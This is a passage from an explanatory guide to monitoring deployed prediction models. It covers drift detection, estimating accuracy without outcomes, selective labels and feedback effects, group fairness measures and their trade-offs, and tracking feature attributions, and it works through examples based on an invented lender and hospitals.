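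*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested drift detectors on 14 datasets in which the new data differed from the old. The models were a recent type that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at the time of use. In one dataset, the examples were men's census records and the new cases were women's. The model was 9.4 percentage points more accurate on the women's records, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm practically every time. On a dataset of credit defaults, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which the researchers counted as harmless, and the maximum mean discrepancy detector again raised an alarm practically every time.

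To test the opposite case, they left the inputs of ten datasets unchanged and swapped the correct answers, an extreme form of concept drift. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, their own detector did no better than when nothing had changed (AUC within 0.03). These nine included the credit data, where accuracy fell by 66.5 points. The detector did better on the tenth only because the researchers' sampling had slightly altered the inputs.

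Swapping answers is an artificial test, but any detector that checks only inputs would miss the change, because the inputs stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a gentler change by gradually weakening the link between two variables in simulated data. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but neither a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nor a similar divergence measure reliably detected the change. A sudden recession could cause the same problem for the lender.

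Part of the problem is that what a detector flags depends on which part of the model it monitors. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray models, the lists of numbers into which a model converts an image before it makes a prediction. They changed only directions that the model's final step does not use, so no output changed by more than a trillionth. Maximum mean discrepancy flagged all six alterations when applied to the representations and none when applied to the outputs. When the researchers instead altered the images, for example by blurring or darkening them, it flagged 97 percent of cases in the representations and 52 percent in the outputs.

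They also tested which signals predicted harm, and the results depended on how they measured harm. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The average shift in the model's output probabilities predicted how much this score would worsen, and its error was less than half that of assuming average harm. The same signal predicted loss of AUC less accurately than that assumption did, and a signal from the model's representations predicted it best. Both models were weaker than the researchers had planned, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, but the contrast between representations and outputs also appeared in two better models.

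When a drift alarm goes off, the lender should check recent outcomes, or obtain some quickly, before deciding whether the model has failed. It also should not assume that the model works just because no alarm has gone off.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Drift tests only detect change, while other methods estimate the model's current accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one family of these methods, importance weighting, which recalculates old results after weighting the old cases to match the new mix of cases. Suppose a diagnostic model was wrong for 5 percent of patients under 65 and 20 percent of older patients, who made up a fifth of the total. Its overall error rate was 8 percent. If half the patients at a new clinic are older, each older patient in the old data gets a weight of 2.5 and each younger one 0.625, and the estimated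 error rate is 12.5 percent. This requires enough older patients in the old data.

A second family of methods estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a calibrated model gives a patient a 5 percent chance of influenza and predicts "no influenza", it has a 95 percent chance of being right. Suppose it gives 800 of 1,000 patients a 5 percent chance and the other 200 a 70 percent chance. Its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 percent. If the next month brings 600 patients of the first kind and 400 of the second, the estimate falls to 85 percent before the laboratory has tested anyone.

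The estimate is only as good as the model's calibration. Suppose another virus with the same symptoms is spreading, so only half of the 400 patients have influenza. The model still gives each of them 70 percent, so the estimate remains 85 percent, but the true accuracy is 77 percent. Importance weighting fails here too, because it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. The lender's estimate of 294 defaults also came from adding up the model's own probabilities, and without outcomes the lender would not have known that the actual number was 412.

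These methods are still worth using when the inputs are what is most likely to change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates performance from calibrated confidence. It is designed mainly for medical images taken under varying conditions, such as on different scanners, and the paper reports stable estimates in most tests. A new scanner changes the image but not the disease, so the assumption is reasonable there, provided the model doesn't become overconfident on the unfamiliar images.

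A model's confidence can also help to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. Nguyen and colleagues changed their detector to raise an alarm only if the model's average confidence had also fallen. The detector then stayed silent in 83 percent of harmless cases instead of 50 percent, while its detection of harmful ones dropped only from 80 to 77 percent. On the credit data, the share of harmless cases in which it stayed silent rose from zero to 62 percent. The rule failed on a bank marketing dataset, where the model lost confidence without losing much accuracy. It would be worse if a model stayed confident while making more errors, because the rule would then suppress a true alarm. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can rule this out without outcomes from the new data.

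A small sample of real answers is therefore more useful than another estimate. A hospital can have specialists check 200 randomly chosen images a month, and Dolin and colleagues suggest adding cases where the model is least certain, because errors tend to concentrate there. The hospital should keep the two samples apart, since an error rate calculated from the least certain cases would be much higher than the model's true rate. A lender can't use this method, because no expert can tell today whether somebody will repay next year.

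### Outcomes seen only for approved cases

Even after the defaults have arrived, the lender knows the outcomes only for applicants it approved. Suppose that 6,000 of its 10,000 applicants have long credit histories and 4,000 have short ones. It approves 84 percent of the first group, of whom 4 percent default, and 21 percent of the second, of whom 11 percent default. Together these make up the 5,880 loans and 294 defaults, a default rate of 5 percent. But applicants with short histories are 40 percent of all applicants and receive only 14 percent of the loans. If the refused applicants in each group would have defaulted at the same rate as the approved ones, the default rate for all applicants would be 6.8 percent.

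The correction weights each borrower by one divided by the probability of approval, here about 1.2 for long histories and 4.8 for short ones. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this with the weights for a changed population. They weight each recorded case by how much more common such cases are in the new population, divided by the probability that its outcome was recorded. They also train a second model to predict how large the error is for each kind of case, and use the weighted outcomes to correct its predictions. This makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the second model.

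Ulichney and Coston tested their method, which corrects for both the change in patients and the selection of whom to test, on US intensive-care records. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true error, their method was the least biased at all three. A method that corrected only for the change in patients became more biased as the choice of whom to test depended more on the patients' characteristics. They also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a marker of heart strain, correcting for selection alone gave a much lower error estimate than the combined method at two hospitals. The true error there is unknown, so that comparison shows only that the choice of method changes the estimate. The method was designed for use before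 a model moves to a new place, but monitoring data also lack outcomes for people who weren't tested.

The method assumes that the recorded information explains who was selected. If a loan officer refuses people because of something they said in an interview that was never written down, refused applicants will differ from approved ones in ways that weighting cannot correct. In the researchers' tests, a hidden factor like this biased every method, and so did a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

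With a strict cut-off, the lender approves only the best-scoring applicants in each group, so the refused are probably riskier and 6.8 percent is probably too low. Weighting cannot correct this, because applicants below the cut-off have zero probability of approval and there are no outcomes to weight. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off to see how they repay. It would lose money on some defaults, and some of those borrowers would be worse off for having received the loan.

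### Warnings that prevent the outcome

A model can look wrong because people acted on its predictions. Suppose a hospital model predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30 percent risk of deteriorating overnight. Nurses check these patients more often, and only 10 deteriorate instead of 30. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.33, which looks like a serious overestimate, although the model was right about what would have happened without the extra care. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to predict 10 percent, nurses may stop the extra checks, and 30 of the next 100 similar patients would deteriorate.

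Davis and colleagues found a milder version of this ambiguity in practice. They tracked a readmission prediction model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to early 2022. In the last year the ratio seemed to be falling, which could mean that the model had become less accurate or that the hospital had become better at keeping patients well. The records might also have missed patients who were readmitted elsewhere. In 2022 they listed outcomes altered by the model itself as an open research question.

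The hospital can partly address this by recording who saw each warning and what they did about it. It can then check calibration among patients whose warnings nobody acted on, though staff may have had good reasons for ignoring them. Running the model silently in some wards for a time gives a cleaner comparison, but withholding warnings is hard to justify once the hospital has evidence that they help. The lender has a similar problem if it calls high-risk borrowers and offers them smaller instalments. It should log those calls so that an analyst does not mistake their success for an error in the model.

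### Averages that hide a failing site or group

Suppose loans arranged by outside brokers account for 60 of the lender's 294 expected defaults, but 120 of these loans default. If the remaining loans produce 174 defaults instead of 234, the overall ratio is exactly 1.00, even though the brokered loans default twice as often as predicted. Changes in the inputs can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two changes in the applicants, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it, that leave the average unchanged. An analyst who watches only that average would miss both.

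Kore and colleagues saw this when they raised the share of X-rays from a single hospital site. Scores averaged over all 14 conditions changed by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. Averages can also make a model appear to fail when it has not. Davis and colleagues monitored a model that predicts suicidal behaviour, tracking how many patients staff had to screen to find one true case. In February 2021 this number jumped from 19 to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population, but it was still 22 among the original patients.

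The remedy is to calculate each measure separately for every site, product and sales channel, and for the protected groups being checked for bias. A team that doesn't know which groups to check can use a test proposed by Dolin and colleagues. It marks each past prediction as right or wrong and compares how the errors are distributed across the inputs before and after release, so it can detect errors becoming concentrated among similar inputs even if their total is unchanged. The team can then search for the group whose performance fell most, excluding groups below a minimum size.

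The minimum size matters because small groups vary so much. In a branch with 100 loans a month, the expected number of defaults is five, but there will be nine or more about one month in 16 by chance alone. With 20 such branches, at least one will look that bad in nearly three months out of four. Pooling six months of loans raises the expected number to 30, and the same ratio would then mean 54 defaults, which would almost never happen by chance. The lender gets a reliable answer about the branch, but half a year later.

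## Measuring bias over time

Most bias measures are reliability measures that an analyst calculates for each group and then compares. The invented lender in the example below never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid, so the example assumes that 92 percent of group A's applicants and 88 percent of group B's would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
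| Approved | 4,800 | 1,080 |
| Approved and repaid | 4,560 | 1,026 |
| Approved and defaulted | 240 | 54 |
| Would repay if approved (assumed) | 7,360 | 1,760 |
| Would default if approved (assumed) | 640 | 240 |

### Approval rates, error rates and calibration

The lender's baseline selection-rate ratio, group B's approval rate divided by group A's, is 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90.

The four-fifths rule divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that the selection procedure has an adverse impact on the group. When a lender approves nearly everyone, the ratio can hide a large difference in refusal rates. If the lender approved 98 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B, the ratio would be 0.92, but the lender would be refusing group B five times as often. The lender should calculate the ratio for both the model's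 recommendations and the final decisions, because human reviewers can widen or narrow a gap.

The four-fifths rule is losing official support in the United States. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978 and which lenders have borrowed from. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' treatment of disparate impact (unequal effects, intended or not) conflicts with employment discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House its proposal to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the commission planned a final rule for November 2026.

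Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not agree with it. A US lender that stops calculating its disparate impact ratio risks liability if courts still accept disparate impact claims, and it loses a simple sign that its decisions have changed.

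Gaps in error rates compare people who deserved the same decision. Here a "positive" is an approval, and the correct decision is to approve applicants who would repay. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. It is 62.0 percent in group A (4,560 of 7,360) and 58.3 percent in group B (1,026 of 1,760), a gap of 3.7 percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of future defaulters whom the lender approves. It is 37.5 percent in group A and 22.5 percent in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points.

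Calibration within groups means that borrowers with the same score default at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. The lender can check this by calculating the observed-to-expected ratio of defaults for each group. If 38 of group B's borrowers default when 54 were expected to, the ratio is 0.70, which suggests that the model overstates that group's risk and that the lender is refusing people it should approve.

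Predictive parity means that approved borrowers default at the same rate in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a score can fail this test at a particular cut-off even if it is equally well calibrated for both groups. For example, if most of group B's approved borrowers score just above the cut-off while most of group A's score higher, group B's will default more often, although a given score means the same default risk in both groups.

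### Why the measures cannot all be equal

For any one group, let r be the share of applicants who would repay, t the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and v the share of approved borrowers who repay. Out of N applicants, the lender approves N × r × t who repay and N × (1 − r) × f who default. The number of defaulters per repayer among approved borrowers is therefore

(1 − v) / v = (1 − r) × f / (r × t)

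and rearranging gives

f = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × t

Chouldechova uses this equation, in slightly different notation, for tools that predict reoffending. If two groups have the same v and t but different r, their false positive rates must differ, unless all approved borrowers repay or the lender approves no creditworthy applicants. In the example, v is 0.95 in both groups, and the equation gives a false positive rate of 11.5 × 0.0526 × 0.620 = 0.375 for group A and 7.33 × 0.0526 × 0.583 = 0.225 for group B.

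Approval rates have the same problem. The share of applicants who are approved and repay equals the approval rate times v, and it also equals r times t, so the approval rate is r × t / v. The lender's ratio of 0.90 is the product of 0.88/0.92 (0.957), from the assumed difference in repayment, and 0.583/0.620 (0.941), from approving a smaller share of group B's creditworthy applicants. Approving creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups would raise the ratio only to 0.957, unless the lender also accepted more defaults in group B.

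The conflict doesn't depend on having a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that state a probability, such as the probability of default. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. Let p be a group's default rate, y the average score of its defaulters and x that of its repayers. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of defaults, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or

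(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal outcome rates. The result applies equally to scores people assign by judgement.

A public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates US defendants' risk of reoffending, arose because two measures of bias conflicted. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that about the same share of defendants rated high-risk reoffended in both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were correct in records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51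 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, if high-risk ratings had been equally accurate for both groups and COMPAS had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

An organisation should choose which measure to act on according to which error does the most harm and which figures it can obtain. A lender can use the selection-rate ratio as an early signal and calibration within groups as a slower check on the model itself. The lender can estimate error rates only if it approves a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. A clinic that tests every patient should compare false negative rates, because a missed illness is the main harm. Systems that write text need other measures, because approval rates do not measure problems such as a chatbot's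 political bias. The organisation should record its choice in its monitoring plan. It should also compare each gap between groups with its baseline as well as with zero, because some gaps are unavoidable when outcome rates differ between groups.

### How certain a ratio is

Suppose group B's approval rate falls to 46 percent one month while group A's stays at 60 percent. The ratio of the two rates drops to 0.77, below the lender's threshold. The standard error of an approval rate s among n applicants is √(s × (1 − s) / n), and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate. The table treats group A's rate as exact because, with 8,000 applicants, its uncertainty is small.

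| Applicants in group B | Interval for group B's rate | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44% to 48% | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 36% to 56% | 0.60 to 0.93 |

With 2,000 applicants, the fall from 54 percent is clear because it is about seven standard errors. It is slightly less certain that the underlying ratio is below 0.80, because the interval just reaches that value. With 100 applicants, the interval includes the old rate of 54 percent, so the rate may not have changed. Even if the underlying rate were still 54 percent, chance would push such a small group's ratio below 0.80 in about one month in ten. Repeated monthly checks would add to these false alarms.

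The interval matters only for some questions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model a system's decisions as tosses of coins whose bias may change, and they treat fairness in the tosses separately from fairness in the coins. The lender's approval of 46 of 100 applicants is a fact about the tosses and can be established by counting. The interval is an estimate of the coin's bias, here the chance that the next similar applicant will be approved.

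Pooling several months helps, as it does with small branches. With 100 applicants, a test at the usual 5 percent level would detect a fall from 54 to 46 percent only about one time in three. With 300, it would detect it about four times in five. But if the fall happens in the last of three months, the pooled rate is 51.3 percent and the ratio 0.86, so the ratio would not reach the lender's threshold until later. Small organisations could also pool data with each other. In 2022, Davis and colleagues suggested exploring whether hospitals could monitor models together through the networks they use to exchange health records. Lenders that use the same model could share monthly totals by group, though a pooled figure could hide a problem at one of them.

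Defaults are rarer than approvals, so measuring calibration within groups requires more data. Chance alone could move group B's monthly count of 54 expected defaults by about 14 either way, or 26 percent. Over a year of loans, with 648 expected defaults, this variation falls to about 8 percent, provided borrowers default independently.

A gap can also exist only for people with a particular combination of traits. In this version of the lender's baseline, the approval rates for groups A and B are the same as before:

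| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56% of 4,000 | 64% of 4,000 | 60% |
| Group B | 66% of 1,000 | 42% of 1,000 | 54% |
| All | 58% | 59.6% | 58.8% |

The approval ratio is 0.90 by group and 0.97 by sex, and neither would prompt an investigation. But the lender approves women in group B only 0.64 times as often as men in the same group. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues more generally that the choice of subgroups determines which differences are visible, and that a conclusion drawn from the total can reverse within subgroups.

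Each added characteristic multiplies the number of combinations. Adding five age bands would divide group B into ten cells averaging 200 applicants. The lender should decide in advance which combinations to check monthly, for example those with past complaints, and pool the others over a year. A statistician can also pull each small cell's rate towards the average of similar cells, which makes the figures steadier but can hide a real difference. If a group sends only ten applications a month, having someone read every refusal is more useful than calculating a rate.

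### Fairness drift in surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked gaps in model performance between groups over ten years. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. They built three models from the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. The models did not use race as an input.

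Each model had two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. The other had a drift detector that monitored calibration across all patients. When calibration worsened, a procedure selected the smallest adequate correction. Over the decade, this process recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
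|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable effect on the widening |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | No effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and wider in later years than without updates |

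Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed while its accuracy gap widened, so a hospital that tracked only one of them would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so neither group benefited. The updates then corrected the men's predictions more than the women's, which brought the gap back. Davis and colleagues suggest that this happened because men accounted for about 91 percent of the operations, so corrections for the whole population mostly fitted men.

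Accuracy can also be misleading about which group is worse off. In 2013 the pneumonia model was nine percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but among patients who developed pneumonia, the share it caught was about 18 points lower for women. Both are possible because pneumonia was rarer among women, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The 18-point estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1 to 34, because few women in the test data developed pneumonia.

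The study shows that gaps can change after release, but is weaker evidence of how often they do. The researchers called it exploratory, judged trends partly by eye, and did not correct for the many comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. They ran the models on past records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions. Even with this many operations, they could not compare other racial groups. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations a quarter, or about five deaths at the overall death rate of 1 percent.

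Gaps can also move when a system's outputs stay the same. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which determine homeowners' tax bills and stay fixed for three years. In the southern suburbs in 2017, if one home was worth twice as much as another, its assessment was about 27 percent lower as a share of its price. This difference shrank to about 23 percent before the county reassessed any homes, because prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. The new machine-learning model that the county introduced there in 2023 had no detectable effect on the gap, although the same model had roughly halved the gap in Chicago.

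Liu concludes that a single evaluation can lead people to attribute the market's effects, good or bad, to the algorithm, and that audits should be timed to market changes rather than fixed dates. New York City's audits of hiring tools are yearly, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 law with one that drops impact assessments. For the lender, a sudden rise in unemployment in the districts where group B lives would be a good reason to check calibration early. Software can make frequent checks easier. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that plots fairness measures as decisions come in, so that a user can see when a measure crosses a limit.

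### When group membership is missing

All these calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations lack those records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law may prevent organisations from collecting them, and that there are mathematically proven limits on what anyone can infer about fairness without the necessary labels.

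The most direct way to get demographic data is to ask people for it. US employers already ask job applicants, and DirectEmployers (2026) advises federal contractors to continue doing so because the government renewed the associated record-keeping requirement in June 2026. US credit rules, by contrast, have generally barred lenders from asking about race or sex for loans other than mortgages, with exceptions such as when lenders test their own compliance.

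Where a lender can legally ask applicants which group they belong to, the main error comes from people who don't answer. Suppose the lender measures a 60 percent approval rate for group A. Half of group B's applicants state their group, and the lender approves 60 percent of them but only 48 percent of the other half. Group B's true approval rate is 54 percent, but the lender would measure 60 percent and find no gap. The lender can reduce this error by telling applicants that the staff who decide on loans never see the answer.

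A second option is to infer membership from names and addresses. The usual method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to the group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. If 30 percent of people with a surname belong to group B, the odds that a person with that surname belongs to group B are 30 to 70. If members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in that person's neighbourhood, the odds become 120 to 70, a probability of 63 percent. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is often only roughly true.

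Errors in inferring group membership tend to shrink the measured difference between groups. Suppose the method correctly identifies 80 percent of group B and wrongly assigns 5 percent of group A to it. The lender would then label 1,600 true members and 400 members of group A as group B. If the true approval rates are 46 percent for group B and 60 percent for group A, and the errors are unrelated to approval, the labelled groups have rates of 48.8 and 59.3 percent. The measured ratio is 0.82 instead of 0.77, so the lender's alarm would not go off.

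However, the errors may be related to approval. Members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods are harder to recognise, and if they are also richer, the people correctly labelled as group B will be poorer than the group as a whole. That would exaggerate the gap. The error can also change as people move, and then the measured ratio will drift even if the lender treats everyone as before. The lender should therefore check the inferred labels every year or so against a sample of people who stated their group.

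It could also compare neighbourhoods without assigning anyone to a group. Liu used each neighbourhood's minority share instead of the owner's race, arguing that a valuation model in a segregated market passes on inequality mostly through location. This method suits property valuation better than lending, since a neighbourhood comparison would miss unequal treatment of two applicants on the same street.

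A third party, such as a statistics office, could hold the group records, match them with the lender's decisions and return only totals, so the lender would never see anyone's ethnicity. But some records will not match because people have moved or the two databases spell their names differently, and this may happen more often in one group than another. Totals for very small groups can also identify individuals, so the third party would have to withhold them, and those are often the groups about which least is known.

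### The EU rule on sensitive data

EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender can monitor gaps by sex or age under ordinary data protection rules. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories in order to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses that provision. The EU's omnibus of July 2026 replaced it with a broader one in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and AI systems that are not high-risk, so the lender qualifies whether or not its scoring model yet counts as high-risk.

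Under Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the processing must be strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that this limit be kept, National Law Review reports. For deployers, the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must also meet all six conditions set out in the article.

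| Condition | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Test whether neighbourhood figures are good enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, with strong security and pseudonymisation | Store group membership under a code instead of a name |
| Strict, documented control of access | Restrict access to its two named analysts |
| No other party receives or accesses the data | Give the provider and the outside statistician only totals |
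| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Keep monthly totals after deleting the records |
| Records explain why the processing was strictly necessary | Write down the reason before collecting anything |

The deletion condition makes repeated measurement difficult, because a lender that corrects a gap must delete the records it used to find the gap, but then needs new ones to check whether it has returned. The ban on access by others also makes it difficult to rely on Article 4a for an arrangement with a third party. If the third party already holds the group records and has its own legal basis for using them, the lender might send it only decisions, but that needs legal advice. Inferring ethnicity from a surname probably doesn't avoid the rule, since the result is still information about a person's ethnic origin.

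Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes. The article permits deployers to measure gaps by ethnicity, but doing so involves substantial paperwork and some legal risk, and there is no penalty under Article 4a for leaving those gaps unmeasured.

### Equal figures and equal treatment

Critics object that equal figures do not prove that people were treated equally or had equal outcomes. Chouldechova accepts much of this, writing that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The lender could, for example, bring its ratio to 1.00 by approving 1,200 of group B's applicants by lottery. At the assumed repayment rate, 144 of them would default instead of 54, and the lender would still refuse 704 creditworthy people. The lender could also approve both groups at the same rate but charge one of them higher interest.

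Outcome data can also be biased. If the lender's staff phone borrowers in group A after a missed payment but only send letters to those in group B, more of group B may end up in default. The model could then be perfectly calibrated to a difference that the lender helped create. The outcome data for COMPAS have a similar weakness, because reoffending appears in the records only if the police make an arrest.

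Bias is still worth measuring, even though these are good reasons not to treat a ratio as proof of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues' result implies that unaided human judgement faces the same conflict between measures, which nobody would see without measurement. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference, and they recommend using it to diagnose weaknesses in the data or design. People who disagree about what would be fair can still use a change in a gap for this purpose.

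Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of group B's branch applications and 40 percent of its online applications. If 70 percent of the group's applications come through branches, its overall approval rate is 54 percent. If that share falls to 30 percent, the overall rate falls to 46 percent, although the rate in each channel is unchanged. An analyst who investigates might find that the lender closed branches in the districts where group B lives. Checking the model alone would not have revealed the closures, and the lender would still have to justify both the closures and the lower online approval rate.

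## Monitoring explanations

Explanations can help show that something has changed. If a lender's stated reasons for refusing loans change from one month to the next, the model, the data or the applicants have probably changed too. But the reasons may also be false, either from the start or because the model has changed since, so somebody has to test them.

### How feature attribution works

Most attribution software uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide responsibility for a prediction among the model's inputs. *DriftGuard* (2026) says that SHAP, a method of calculating these values, is popular because it is based on this theory and works with any kind of model.

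Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 17 percent risk of default, compared with 6 percent for a typical applicant. The model uses debt, length of credit history and income. To divide the 11-point difference among these three inputs, the software calculates the model's prediction for every combination of the applicant's values and typical values.

| Inputs set to the applicant's own values | Predicted risk |
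|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Debt | 10% |
| History | 8% |
| Income | 7% |
| Debt and history | 16% |
| Debt and income | 11% |
| History and income | 9% |
| All three | 17% |

The software can switch the inputs to the applicant's values in six different orders. Debt adds 4 points in the three orders where it comes before history and 8 points in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. History adds 2 points in three orders and 6 in the other three, so its value is 4. Income always adds 1 point, so its value is 1. The three values add up to the full 11 points.

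For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is a set of other inputs, s is the number of inputs in it, v is the prediction when those inputs have the applicant's values, and Σ adds up the results for every possible S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the values from a sample.

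### Tracking attributions over time

To monitor a model this way, an analyst averages the absolute values of each input's attributions over a month's applications and compares the result with the baseline. If the analyst kept the plus and minus signs, an important input could average zero. This would happen if history raised half the applicants' risk by 4 points and lowered the other half's by 4.

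Attribution monitoring gives no alarm for drift in inputs that the model doesn't use, whereas a test of the inputs alone can. For example, if a model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is a × (x − μ), where a is the input's weight, x is the applicant's value and μ is the original average. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the predicted risk by half a point, and the average history falls from eight years to six. With μ still at eight, the average signed attribution rises from zero to one point. If the weight were zero, the attribution would stay at zero however much the input drifted.

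It can also detect changes in how inputs occur together. In an early experiment in *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) drew 50,000 pairs of numbers from each of two populations, one where the paired numbers were unrelated and one where they were slightly correlated. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number separately found no difference between the populations, but the same test found an overwhelming difference in the attributions of a model trained to predict the numbers' product. The lender would gain less if its model only added up points, because each attribution depends on a single input under the formula above.

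Mougan and colleagues also presented an example in which attributions seemed to reveal concept drift. They kept the inputs the same, changed how the outcomes depended on them, and trained a second model on the new outcomes, whose attributions differed from the first model's. But a lender would need the new outcomes to train that second model. If the model and its inputs stay the same, so do the attributions, even if borrowers start to default twice as often. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges this limit, but reports that attribution monitoring detected shifts in the inputs better than the best existing methods.

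The result also depends on how the analyst compares attributions. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked them year by year in credit data. Cosine similarity, which mostly reflects the inputs with the largest attributions, never fell below 0.991, where 1 means identical proportions. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the inputs, fell as low as 0.758, meaning about one pair in eight had switched order. The lowest overlap between top-ten lists was 0.818, or nine shared inputs out of ten. Some of this reordering may be harmless, since two inputs with tiny attributions can switch order without affecting anyone's loan, but the paper treats it as a sign that explanations had become unstable. During downturns, income and employment became more influential and the credit score less so, which a lender would want to know.

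Attributions can also help find the cause of a problem. *DriftGuard*, on supply-chain forecasts, reports that changes in attributions identified causes of drift better than forecast errors alone. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes a way to test such a diagnosis. If an analysis attributes a drop in performance mainly to a shift in incomes, returning incomes to their old distribution should restore most of the lost performance. The analyst repeats this for different sets of inputs and calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual recovery.

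### Why one refusal reason became more common

The lender's software gives one main reason for each refusal. "Short credit history" used to account for 15 percent of these reasons and now accounts for 35 percent. A share can rise only because other reasons have become rarer, so the lender should look at the count first. The lender still refuses 4,120 applicants a month, and the number given this reason has risen from 618 to 1,442.

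The lender resubmits the same 500 old applications every week. This is the most useful check, provided the lender stores the reasons as well as the scores.

| Possible cause | Result on the 500 old applications | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changed the model | Scores change | Version number and notice of changes |
| The provider changed how the software picks reasons | Scores stay the same, reasons change | Ask the provider for the old and new methods |
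| The lender moved its cut-off | Scores stay the same, reasons may change | Log of cut-offs |
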